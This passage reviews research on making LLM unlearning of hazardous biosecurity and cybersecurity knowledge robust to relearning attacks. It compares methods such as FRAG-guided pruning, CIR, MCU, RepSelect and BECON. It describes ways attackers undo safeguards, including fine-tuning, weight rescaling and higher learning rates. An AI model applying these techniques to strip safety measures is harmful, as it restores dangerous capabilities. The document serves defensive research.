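Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) make the case for distance in *From Dormant to Deleted*, which studies image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, then made it unlearn a forget set of 500 atypical pictures of aeroplanes. A network can recognize a typical aeroplane without having trained on that picture, but it has to memorize many of the atypical ones. The reference network, retrained from scratch without the forget set, therefore classifies only about 50% of those pictures correctly.

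Several unlearning methods also lowered accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about 50%. Training on only the retained pictures then raised it to nearly 100%, while the retrained reference model stayed at about 50%. The information about the forgotten pictures must therefore have remained in the unlearned models' weights.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested two properties of the weights as predictors of robustness. One is the L2 distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θᵤ:

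‖θᵤ − θ₀‖ = √(sum over all weights of (new value − old value)²)

The other is linear mode connectivity, which concerns the models on the straight line between the two:

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ₀ + t · θᵤ, for t from 0 to 1

If the loss anywhere on the straight line between the original and unlearned models' weights rises above the level expected from the two ends, there is a barrier between the models. Otherwise, the models are linearly connected, and fine-tuning could in principle return to the original without passing through a worse model.

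The unlearned networks that relearned most easily had weights close to the original's, with no loss barrier on the line between them. A barrier separated the retrained reference from the original. Distance predicted robustness to relearning more reliably than the presence of a barrier did. Connectivity-based fine-tuning, one of the paper's new methods, creates a barrier by raising the loss at the midpoint of the line between the original and unlearned weights. It produced a larger barrier than other methods but moved the weights relatively little, and it was less robust than the methods based on distance.

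Two methods, Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg, push the weights away from their original values. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set to repair the damage. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) later combined gradient ascent with noise and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step.

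### What distance costs

The next table shows results for two methods on CIFAR-10 as unlearning runs longer. The weight decay method fine-tunes on the retain set with weight decay, so the weights slowly move away from those of the original network. The attack uses only retain data.

| Method | Passes over the data | Test accuracy before attack (%) | Forget accuracy before attack (%) | Test accuracy after attack (%) | Forget accuracy after attack (%) |
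|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 |
| Weight decay | 10 | 92.5 | 94.5 | 93.4 | 99.3 |
| Weight decay | 30 | 91.7 | 77.8 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| Weight decay | 50 | 90.3 | 60.0 | 93.1 | 82.2 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 88.2 | 41.8 | 92.8 | 66.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 84.5 | 43.5 | 90.1 | 61.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 86.0 | 45.8 | 89.6 | 58.6 |

The weight decay rows fit the trade-off view well. Going from 10 passes to 100 lowers test accuracy by 4.3 points and cuts the share of lost forget accuracy that the attack regains from 87% to 42%. Forget accuracy after the attack is also much lower, so the result holds on either measure.

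Most of that lost test accuracy is easy to recover, however. The attack is ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, which the developer could do before releasing the network. It brings test accuracy back to 92.8%, only one point below its level after a single pass of unlearning, while forget accuracy stays far below its original level. Further retain training might bring more of it back. Weight Distortion works much faster, gaining nearly all its resistance in one pass, but its test accuracy stays around 90% after the same fine-tuning.

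Siddiqui and colleagues describe a fundamental tension between robustness and test accuracy, because the most robust methods they compared had the lowest test accuracy. The retrained reference shows that the tension isn't inevitable. On Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs, the reference had a test accuracy of 86.4% and a forget accuracy of 63.5% after retain-only training. Weight Dist Reg was less accurate and less robust, at 84.3% and 73.9%. A network can be well separated from the original and still work well, but the quick ways of separating them lower test accuracy.

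Distance-based methods also need careful tuning. When Siddiqui and colleagues applied their Weight Dist Reg settings to ResNet-34, which has about twice as many weights as the original network, the unlearned pictures were easy to relearn. These experiments all use memorized pictures, which, like TOFU's invented authors, are probably easier to isolate than hazardous knowledge.

### Distance in language models

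How far unlearning moves the weights predicts robustness poorly in language models. Chen and colleagues compared several methods on TOFU, using Llama models with one and three billion weights. In the larger model, pruning whole neurons moved the weights an average distance of 192, while NPO moved them 1.5. They then measured recovery by extraction strength, which is how completely the model reproduces the forgotten answers. An attacker with both forget and retain data raised it by 0.257 after neuron pruning and by 0.198 after NPO, so the pruned model recovered more even though its weights had moved more than a hundred times as far. In the smaller model the order was reversed, with rises of 0.113 after neuron pruning and 0.205 after NPO.

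Weights can also move a large distance through changes unrelated to forgetting, such as the random noise that left cybersecurity knowledge nearly intact, or through changes that simply break the model. Zeroing the largest 3% of weights in the smaller model's feed-forward layers moved it a distance of 236 and reduced utility to zero.

Linear mode connectivity carried over even less well. Chen and colleagues found a barrier only in the four neuron-pruned models. The other 42 models had none, although they differed widely in how easily they relearned.

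Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, followed the line from the original model's weights to the unlearned model's and found that the model behaves like the original for much of the way, with strong forgetting only past some threshold. The model loses word-for-word recall before it loses knowledge. A model just past the threshold may therefore need only a small weight change to cross back, but moving the weights farther helps only if the attacker's training moves them back along that line.

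Cheng and Amiri's most relevant result suggests that something other than how far the weights move can improve robustness. They connected two NPO models by a path in weight space along which forgetting held, then averaged the weights of both models and three others on the path. The averaged model resisted fine-tuning on Wikipedia text much better than ordinary NPO did. An average can't be farther from the original model than the farthest model in it, so extra distance is an unlikely explanation. Cheng and Amiri attribute the improvement to a flatter loss around the averaged model. They tested it only by fine-tuning on unrelated text, which is a weak attack.

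A more basic problem with using distance to measure robustness is that two models can have very different weights and behave identically. In a language model's attention layers, one set of weights produces queries, another produces keys, and the layer multiplies them. Multiplying the query weights by 8 and dividing the key weights by 8 therefore moves the weights a long way but changes no outputs and removes no knowledge from the model.

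Such rescaling can still change how fast a model learns. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, attacked a 6.9-billion-weight model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data. After 293 steps of plain gradient descent, the model answered 58.5% of the attacker's training questions correctly. With the queries and keys rescaled by 8, it answered 69.3%. A different rescaling slowed learning in an unfiltered model, which reached 60% accuracy at step 225 instead of step 125. An attacker can rescale the weights in one pass without any data, so resistance that depends on their scale is easy to remove. So it seems that no score based only on the size or position of weight changes can guarantee robustness, though such a score may still help compare ordinary unlearning methods.

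### Measuring where the change falls

Chen and colleagues propose a score for placement, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap, or FRAG. Each weight in a layer multiplies one input channel, which is one of the numbers arriving from the layer before. Let aⱼ be the typical size of channel j on forget data and bⱼ its typical size on retain data. For the weight Wᵢⱼ, which connects channel j to output i, the importance to each set is

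Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · aⱼ / (bⱼ + ε) for the forget set

Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · bⱼ / (aⱼ + ε) for the retain set

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If D is the list of squared weight changes, then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

The cosine is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they have no overlap. A high FRAG therefore means the largest changes fall on weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set.

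For example, suppose two weights each have size 1. The first weight's channel has size 2 on forget data and 0.5 on retain data, and the second's has the reverse. The forget importances are then 4 and 0.25, and the retain importances are 0.25 and 4. Changing only the first weight gives a FRAG of about 0.94, and changing both equally gives 0. Making either change ten times larger multiplies the distance by ten but leaves FRAG the same.

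The reason to expect such changes to last lies in how fine-tuning works. A linear layer computes yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ, so the gradient for one weight is

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂yᵢ) · xⱼ

If channel j is inactive on retain data, xⱼ is 0, so an attack that trains only on retain data never moves the weight. The same mechanism protected the deleted link between France and Paris in the toy example. An attacker with forget data can activate the channel again, which weakens the protection.

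Channels in real models are rarely completely inactive, though, and most attackers use AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. A weight whose channel is weakly but consistently active on retain data may therefore move almost as fast as any other. Chen and colleagues describe their argument as local and first-order, so it is best treated as a reason to test whether placement matters.

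### Does placement predict recovery?

To test FRAG, Chen and colleagues took 30 unlearned models from five methods and attacked each with forget and retain data. They excluded collapsed models and ranked the rest by distance, FRAG and recovery. A rank correlation of −1 would mean a higher score always goes with less recovery, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Models | Distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
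| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| Without the six from Chen and colleagues' own pruning method | −0.10 | −0.74 |

On these figures, FRAG is a good predictor and distance predicts almost nothing once the paper's own method is left out. But the FRAG figures don't match the scores printed for individual models elsewhere in the paper. Recomputing the correlations from those scores reproduces both distance figures, but gives only about −0.6 and −0.3 for FRAG. Rounding error is too small to explain the gap. FRAG still predicts better than distance on the printed scores, but by a smaller margin.

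The recomputed figures are weaker because FRAG mostly separates pruning from methods that change nearly every weight a little, such as NPO and RMU, whose scores are all close to zero. In the smaller Llama model, RMU's scores matched or exceeded NPO's in all three tests, although the model recovered two to eight times as much after RMU. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks these methods only coarsely. FRAG also depends heavily on how one estimates a weight's importance. Replacing Chen and colleagues' estimate with Fisher information, a common measure based on squared gradients, changed the correlation from negative to +0.57.

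### Pruning harder

Comparisons in which the experimenter controls placement are better evidence than correlations. Chen and colleagues built such a method, Forget–Retain Pruning or FRP, which is the pruning method in the earlier tables. Within each row of a layer's weights, it computes

score = rank of F − β · rank of R + λ · rank of |W|

and sets the weights with the highest scores to zero. Here β sets the size of the retain penalty, and λ favours large weights so that the edit has some effect. Sparsity is the share of weights removed.

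The next table shows results for the one-billion-weight model after unlearning 10% of TOFU's authors, when the attacker has only retain data. The retrained reference has a utility of 0.593 and an extraction strength of about 0.06 before and after the attack.

| Sparsity | Utility before attack | Extraction strength before attack | Extraction strength after attack | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
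| 0.5% | 0.544 | 0.163 | 0.219 | 0.055 |
| 1% | 0.520 | 0.107 | 0.147 | 0.041 |
| 2% | 0.461 | 0.078 | 0.114 | 0.036 |
| 3% | 0.408 | 0.062 | 0.100 | 0.037 |
| 5% | 0.316 | 0.051 | 0.076 | 0.025 |
| 7% | 0.245 | 0.045 | 0.068 | 0.023 |
| 10% | 0.143 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.026 |

Stronger pruning mainly makes the model forget more in the first place. As utility drops, extraction strength after the attack falls from 0.219 to 0.064, but about four fifths of that improvement comes from a 0.125 fall in extraction strength before the attack. Looking only at the post-attack values therefore makes the trade-off between utility and robustness seem stronger than it is. Recovery falls by only 0.029. Half of that reduction comes from the first step, from 0.5% to 1%, which lowers utility by just 0.024, while the remaining steps lower it by 0.377.

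Past 3%, the model reproduces less of the forgotten answers than the retrained reference does, so further pruning probably damages its ability to write answers at all. Chen and colleagues recommend stopping once the model has forgotten enough, because making it more robust reduces its utility. Varying β instead of sparsity gave similar results, with recovery staying between 0.025 and 0.037 while utility ranged from 0.220 to 0.481.

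Extra pruning helps more against an attacker who also has the forget set. When sparsity rose from 1.5% to 5%, recovery under that attack fell from 0.079 to 0.043, but there was also a large loss of utility, from 0.483 to 0.315. Only about half of the improvement in extraction strength after the attack came from deeper forgetting, and the rest came from greater robustness.

### Equal utility and equal distance

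FRP reduces utility more than most methods do, so its robustness might simply come from this damage. Chen and colleagues checked this by running FRP and RMU at many strengths and comparing models with about the same utility. The table gives the recovery after an attack with forget and retain data, for models that had unlearned 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. A dash means no RMU model had that utility.

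| Utility before attack | RMU, 1% | FRP, 1% | RMU, 5% | FRP, 5% | RMU, 10% | FRP, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.52 | 0.486 | 0.101 | 0.279 | 0.086 | 0.304 | 0.156 |
| About 0.45 | – | 0.052 | 0.263 | 0.056 | 0.228 | 0.075 |
| About 0.38 | – | 0.035 | 0.257 | 0.053 | – | 0.058 |

At equal utility, recovery is 1.9 to 4.9 times lower with FRP than with RMU. Applying RMU more strongly adds little robustness. With 5% of the authors, lowering its utility from 0.52 to 0.38 reduces recovery only from 0.279 to 0.257. FRP at its gentlest setting in the table, with a recovery of 0.086, is far more robust than RMU at its most damaging setting. The choice of method affects robustness much more here than the amount of capability given up.

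FRP, however, does become more robust when it loses more utility. With 10% of the authors, lowering its utility from 0.52 to 0.38 cuts recovery from 0.156 to 0.058. The strong claim that capability cost and robustness are largely independent fits RMU in this table, but not FRP.

This comparison also doesn't separate the effect of which weights move from the effect of how far they move. At its standard setting, FRP moves this model's weights about 90 times as far as RMU does, so distance could explain the result equally well. Comparing FRP with neuron pruning is fairer, because pruning moves the weights about as far as FRP does. The attack is the same as in the last table, after unlearning 10% of the authors.

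| Method and sparsity | Distance moved | Utility before attack | Extraction strength before attack | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron pruning, 2.5% | 86.3 | 0.539 | 0.274 | 0.173 |
| FRP, 1.5% | 89.1 | 0.483 | 0.090 | 0.079 |
| Neuron pruning, 5% | 120.1 | 0.499 | 0.131 | 0.144 |
| FRP, 4% | 122.8 | 0.366 | 0.054 | 0.049 |

At nearly equal distance, FRP recovers less than half as much as neuron pruning. But it also loses more utility in both pairs, so the damage is again unequal. The two middle rows largely avoid this problem. FRP at 1.5% has almost the same utility as neuron pruning at 5%, but its weights moved only three quarters as far and it recovered 0.079 instead of 0.144. Neither distance nor damage can easily explain that difference, so it is the best evidence in these experiments that recovery depends on which weights move.

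The advantage may be smaller outside TOFU. On news articles, with a seven-billion-weight model and a retain-only attack, FRP had a recovery of 0.067 and neuron pruning 0.072, but FRP's utility was lower, at 0.379 compared with 0.432. RMU had a recovery of 0.205 and a utility of 0.496. Chen and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so it is unclear whether the smaller differences would recur in a repeat. Good placement also does not stop an attacker who has the forget set and trains for long enough, as the ten-pass attack on the FRP model showed.

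### Knowledge in known weights

Methods such as FRP rely on a guess about where a model stores its knowledge. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location in advance. They trained models with one and seven billion weights on the personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of most of the model's weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any of the model's weights. Three groups formed the forget set and the other three the retain set.

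When Boglioni and colleagues tested the models' answers, existing unlearning methods seemed to have worked. But the methods had largely missed the weights that held the details they were meant to remove, and attacks brought those details back. A simple gradient method restricted to those weights erased the details well and resisted the attacks. The same kind of loss can therefore produce fragile or lasting forgetting, depending on which weights the update can change.

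Other work that restricts edits suggests the same. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) confines them to the parts of a model that look up facts, and reports more resistance to relearning with fewer side effects. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes edits that reach deep into the network but concentrate on the neurons that encode toxicity. The resulting models resisted relearning better than models trained with NPO. Edits can also be restricted by choosing directions in a layer's activations instead of individual weights. In one such test by Sondej and colleagues, unlearning lowered the average probability of the targeted biosecurity answers from 16.0% to 2.0% with almost no change on ordinary text, and relearning raised it to 3.8%.

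LACUNA is an unusually favourable case, because the forget and retain groups have separate weights by design. It can't show whether hazardous knowledge in an ordinary model is equally separable. A developer also doesn't know where that knowledge is in an ordinary model, and finding it may be difficult. Boglioni and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the success of an edit did not depend on whether it changed the weights that localization methods had selected. They also cite evidence that these methods select largely the same neurons for different memorized texts. Editing those neurons could leave the target knowledge in place and damage knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

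## Methods that aim for robustness without added damage

Chen and colleagues' pruning method made forgetting last longer than RMU did at equal utility, but it still lowered utility more than most methods do. Other researchers have looked for ways to add robustness with almost no loss of capability. Some filter the weight update so that it leaves shared knowledge intact. Others reshape the loss around the unlearned model so that an attacker's first training steps achieve little. If they have succeeded, models can be more robust at a given level of capability than ordinary methods suggest.

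### From masking weights to removing directions

In addition to its sign-based mask, MUDMAN (Meta-Unlearning with Disruption Masking and Normalization) trains against a simulated attacker, as TAR does, and rescales every unlearning update to a fixed length, which steadies training.

The mask depends on a sample of retain data, and damage to that sample never exactly matches damage elsewhere. Sondej and Yang showed this with the sentence about Paris. They used the sentence about Rome to decide which weights to protect, then measured the damage to the sentence about Madrid. Masking individual weights prevented much of that damage, but not all of it. Removing whole rows and columns of the weight matrix worked better, cutting the damage from 33% of the useful unlearning to 5%.

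Damage runs along rows and columns because of how a layer learns. For a single token, the update is

ΔW = −η · g aᵀ

where a is the list of activations entering the layer, g is the gradient at its output and η is the learning rate. On another text, with activations b, this update changes the layer's output by −η · g · (a·b). Suppose a has length 10 along a direction common to all sentences about capitals, and length 1 along a direction specific to Paris. Let b have length 10 along the common direction and length 1 along one specific to Madrid. Then a·a is 101 and a·b is 100, so the update affects Madrid almost as much as Paris. If the developer subtracts the common part of a before computing the update, the effect on Madrid falls to 0 and the effect on Paris to 1. The update is now selective but about a hundred times weaker, which is a good reason to rescale it.

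CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations) automates this subtraction. It finds the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) of the activations and gradients on the forget set. It removes the mean and the top 24 components from the activations, and the mean and the top 36 from the gradients, then computes the update from what is left. It recalculates the components after every pass over the data.

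CIR can work with any forget loss. Sondej and Yang got their best results with one they call MLP breaking, which acts on the feed-forward part of each layer, where models are thought to store most facts:

L = max(0, h · h₀) / (average length of h₀)²

Here h is the feed-forward output on forget text and h₀ is the same output in the original model. The loss reaches zero once the two are at right angles. Circuit Breakers, an earlier method, minimizes the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations. A model can lower that cosine by adding a large random vector, which disrupts other abilities and leaves the original content in place.

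### What CIR's ratios compare

Sondej and Yang used CIR to remove biosecurity and cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B. They then ran a held-out attack for 100 passes, which gave the attacker plenty of time, and recorded the peak of the smoothed accuracy curve.

In the latest version of the paper, CIR reduces accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the best baseline, Circuit Breakers, on biosecurity and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. Sondej and Yang's abstract for NeurIPS 2025 gave ratios of 30 and 6. Each ratio is CIR's drop in accuracy divided by the baseline's, which is tiny. If accuracy starts at about 64% and can fall no lower than 25%, the largest possible drop is 39 points, so a ratio of 80 means the baseline's drop was at most about half a point. The ratio would have halved if the baseline had reduced accuracy by another half point.

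The paper also reports that CIR disrupts general performance 30 times less than the baselines do. This figure is the ratio of two limits that the experimenters set. They stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, and the baselines when it had risen by 3%, because the baselines produce almost no forgetting within the stricter limit. The baselines were therefore allowed more damage, which favours them if damage makes unlearning more robust.

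The researchers also searched over settings to compare methods, limiting each to a 0.5% rise in loss. They used no retain training and changed only layers 6 to 12. Cybersecurity accuracy after the attack was 57.2% with the Circuit Breakers loss alone, 43.7% with CIR added, and 37.4% with CIR and MLP breaking. The CIR filter therefore reduced accuracy about twice as much as the new MLP breaking loss did.

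The tests were small. The final comparison used 112 biosecurity and 165 cybersecurity questions, and only about a fifth of each set was held out from the attacker. Some of the recovery on cybersecurity may have come from the model learning to pick long answers rather than recovering knowledge. On the questions where the attack raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% on the others.

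### Moving the filter into the loss

A different group tested CIR in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026) and added a filter of its own, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). CIR filters the gradients that a loss produces, whereas MCU changes the loss. It first removes the dominant directions from the activations:

P(h) = h − Σₖ (h · vₖ) vₖ, for k from 0 to K − 1

where v₀ is the mean direction and the other v's are the top principal components. MCU then applies MLP breaking to P(h) and P(h₀) instead of h and h₀. Training can no longer lower the loss by changing only the dominant directions, which relearning reverses fastest.

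The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy is the average probability the model assigns to the correct option. The held-out attack ran for 100 passes on the two WMDP subjects and 30 on Years, Deeb and Roger's set of historical dates. The original model's accuracy was 65.1% on MMLU and 57.6%, 64.0% and 68.4% on the three forget sets.

| Method | Cybersecurity: MMLU (%) | After attack (%) | Biosecurity: MMLU (%) | After attack (%) | Years: MMLU (%) | After attack (%) |
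|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP breaking | 61.8 | 55.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 | 60.8 | 51.5 |
| With MCU | 60.4 | 52.0 | 60.3 | 57.5 | 61.5 | 49.5 |
| With CIR | 65.0 | 37.2 | 64.8 | 29.7 | 64.6 | 39.4 |
| With CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 31.6 | 64.5 | 26.4 | 63.8 | 30.9 |
| With CIR and sharpness-aware training | 65.3 | 28.5 | 64.9 | 31.4 | 64.3 | 36.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding it to MLP breaking cut accuracy after the attack by 12 to 29 points and reduced the loss in MMLU score. This is the closest to an independent replication of CIR, although the second group reused Sondej and Yang's WMDP questions and forget loss.

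The researchers gave each method its own stopping limit, chosen to bring forget accuracy close to guessing, so damage was again not matched across methods. Loss on Wikipedia text rose by 13% to 36% with MLP breaking alone, and by 1% or less with CIR added. The more damaged models were less robust, so greater damage, the explanation the trade-off view would require, can't account for CIR's advantage.

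MCU did little by itself. Adding it to CIR lowered accuracy after the attack by a further 3 to 9 points, while lowering MMLU by less than one point. These gains are harder to trust because the biosecurity test held out only about 29 questions, so a single question changes accuracy by more than three points. The researchers also chose K by looking at accuracy after the attack. On biosecurity, that accuracy was 36.7% with K = 2, which is worse than CIR alone, but it was between 24% and 27% for every reported K from 4 to 32.

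Several further tests support MCU. When the researchers stopped CIR alone and CIR with MCU at nearly the same forget accuracy, about 24% on cybersecurity, the attack raised accuracy to 38.9% with CIR alone and 32.6% with MCU added. Removing the same number of middle-ranked or random directions left accuracy after the attack at about 37%, no better than CIR alone, so MCU's benefit depends on removing the dominant directions. MCU also lowered the cybersecurity score after the attack by five to six points in two other models, Gemma 2 and Qwen3.

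An attacker who knows about MCU might target activations directly. To test this, the researchers trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on the attacker's share of the facts. This attack raised cybersecurity accuracy to 58.6% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent and 35.8% for CIR, but only to 28.7% for CIR with MCU.

### The same limit for every method

Sondej and colleagues, who developed CIR, introduced RepSelect in June 2026 and this time held every method to the same limit on damage. They stopped each run before the model's predictions on Wikipedia text differed from the original model's by more than 0.01 in KL divergence. They gave each method 30 trials to find the settings that best withstood the attack. The attacker fine-tuned the model for ten passes on related harmful data, at a learning rate tuned so that recovery levelled off within that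 time.

RepSelect adds up the weight gradient over the whole forget set and finds its 512 strongest directions. It shrinks these directions, whereas CIR would delete them. It does this twice, once on the activation side of the gradient and once on the output side. Each time, it multiplies the update along direction i by λ_min/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the strength of that direction and λ_min is the strength of the weakest of the 512. The share that survives both is therefore (λ_min/λᵢ)², so a direction 20 times as strong as the weakest keeps 0.25% of its update. RepSelect then changes the weights in a single step. Before computing the gradient, it trains a temporary add-on to the model on the forget set to bring out the unwanted behaviour, so that the gradient targets it. The add-on helped little with hazardous knowledge, but it mattered for tendencies such as sycophancy, which a model may not show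 by default.

In all 15 combinations of three models and five forget sets, RepSelect reduced the probability of the forgotten answers, measured after the attack, by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five baselines. For biosecurity in Llama-3.1-8B, the probability after the attack was 3.8% with RepSelect, 14.8% with NPO and 16.8% for the original model. RepSelect lowered MMLU by only 0.2 points. Five other attacks, including quantization and fine-tuning on harmless biology text, left the probability below 3%.

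These ratios also have small denominators, because NPO had lowered the answer probability only from 16.0% to 13.7% before the attack. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence that NPO can't produce much forgetting within such a tight limit, and weaker evidence about whether that forgetting lasts.

Sondej and colleagues also varied the limit to test directly whether extra damage makes unlearning more robust. As they loosened it from 0.003 to 0.3, RepSelect's answer probability after the attack fell from 7.7% to 0.5%. Up to a limit of 0.03, MMLU stayed between 68.7% and 70.4%, close to the original model's 71.3% in this test. It then dropped to 61.4% at 0.1 and 49.4% at 0.3. RepSelect therefore gained some of its robustness with little loss in MMLU, but the further gains came with a loss of 10 to 22 points.

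This result fits poorly with the claim that selectivity matters but strength doesn't. It also differs from Sondej and Yang's earlier runs, where forgetting achieved after a 0.1% rise in loss usually did not last. General damage may explain part of the gain at the loosest limit, since a model that has lost 22 points on MMLU probably gives many correct answers less readily. The baselines stayed above 11% at every limit, but they used settings chosen for a limit of 0.01 and might have done better with new ones.

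### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Filtering decides which directions the edit uses. Fan, Jia and colleagues took another approach in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (February 2025), which tries to make the forget loss flat around the unlearned model. They adapted sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training technique that looks for weights whose neighbours perform almost as well. Applied to unlearning, it minimizes

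max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + α · L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the weights and δ for a shift of length at most ρ. Before each update, the program moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that undoes the forgetting fastest. It computes the forget gradient there, then applies it to the unshifted weights. This is a one-step version of the simulated attacks in TAR.

An attacker can move the weights farther than ρ, however. The default ρ is 0.01, whereas NPO moved the weights of a three-billion-parameter model by a distance of 1.5 in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A flat region that small may give little protection against a long attack.

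Tests by other groups gave mixed results. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, SAM left NPO's accuracy after the attack almost unchanged on cybersecurity and Years, and lowered it from 66.7% to 61.9% on biosecurity. SAM helped MLP breaking more, lowering its accuracy after the attack by about 10 points on biosecurity, but it also lowered MMLU by 1.2 points. The results for MLP breaking with SAM on cybersecurity and Years are identical in every column, so one of them is probably a copying error.

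The researchers conclude that SAM's gains are inconsistent and that it often reduces utility. This is a fair summary, although in the table above, CIR with SAM beat CIR with MCU by three points on cybersecurity and also had higher MMLU accuracy. Adding SAM to RMU with CIR made the model more robust, lowering biosecurity accuracy after the attack from 47.6% to 33.0%, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 63.7% to 57.2%.

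Sondej and colleagues found no benefit from adding SAM to NPO. Under their limit of 0.01, the answer probability after the attack was 15.6% with SAM and 14.8% without it, and making ρ ten times larger changed nothing. They reused NPO's settings without tuning them for SAM. NPO had also caused so little forgetting under this limit that there was almost none for SAM to protect.

### Plateaus that slow the attacker

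*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces BECON, a method meant to slow down harmful fine-tuning. BECON is usually a defence for models trained to refuse harmful requests, but the paper also adds it to NPO.

Earlier work on immunization relied on the condition number, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. With curvatures of 100 and 1, gradient descent becomes unstable at learning rates above 0.02. At that rate it covers only 2% of the remaining distance along the flatter direction in each step, so it needs about 114 steps to cover 90%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a large condition number doesn't guarantee slow learning, because the loss can still fall quickly along steep directions. For losses with no negative curvature, one step of gradient descent reduces the loss by at most

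η · ‖∇L‖²

where η is the learning rate and ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. BECON therefore also creates a plateau, a region where the gradient of the harmful loss is small. It takes one short trial step towards the harmful behaviour, measures how much the harmful loss falls, and trains the model to make that fall smaller.

Most of the reduction in harmful answers comes from the plateau. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. Without either component, the model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

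The unlearning experiment removed biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B and then attacked the model by training it on forget data. NPO alone left WMDP accuracy at 26%. Three passes of fine-tuning raised it to 51%, and training on 60 samples raised it to 63%. With BECON added, accuracy stayed at 26% after the three passes and reached 36% with the 60 samples. These attacks were far shorter than the 100 passes used against CIR and MCU.

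Their longer attacks on safety training suggest what might happen next. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning on only harmful data. The RepNoise defence pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards noise.

| Passes over the data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
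| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

BECON resisted the attack well for ten passes but had failed by fifty. An attacker could make it fail in five passes by increasing the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, which raised the harmful share from 1.0% to 47.9%. Nguyen and colleagues accept that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. Their analysis also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas these attacks used AdamW, which enlarges small gradients and so partly cancels the benefit of a plateau.

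The delay also came with some loss of capability. The immunized Llama-2-7B lost only half a point on MMLU, but it lost 4.6 points on ARC-Easy, which has school science questions, and 3.7 on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning. Its score rose by 3.6 points on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

### Hidden costs and gentle methods that fail

Other methods show how much the apparent damage depends on how it is measured. Margin calibration, an unlearning method published in July 2026, won every relearning comparison in its developers' tests and barely changed MMLU, but it won only 6 of 84 comparisons of model utility. A count of wins doesn't show how large the losses were. Still, MMLU alone would have suggested that this robustness came without added damage, just as it missed most of the damage from TAR.

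*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, February 2026) introduced K-FADE. The method estimates which weight changes would disturb the model's behavior on the retain set and steers the unlearning update away from them. K-FADE does little damage as a result, but McKinney and colleagues found that neither it nor the methods they compared it with withstood fine-tuning.

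That finding is hard to square with RepSelect's success, because the two methods rest on similar mathematics. Sondej and colleagues show that the update that forgets most for a given disturbance to the retain set is approximately proportional to

Σ_g⁻¹ · G · Σ_a⁻¹

where G is the forget gradient, and Σ_a and Σ_g describe how much activations and output gradients vary along each direction on retain data. Dividing by them shrinks the update wherever retained text depends on the weights. Sondej and colleagues now recommend a version of RepSelect that approximates this formula, and it withstood their attacks better than the version in their main tests. So a rule designed only to limit damage produced lasting forgetting in one group's experiments and fragile forgetting in another's.

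The two groups used different models, data and attacks, so the obvious next test would be to run both methods under the same attack. RepSelect also edits only feed-forward layers and applies the formula only along the strongest directions, and either choice might matter. Protecting the retain set can't be enough to make unlearning robust, because a method can protect it by suppressing the forgotten answers close to the output, which leaves the knowledge in earlier layers, where fine-tuning can recover it.

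## Whether a broader forget set makes recovery harder

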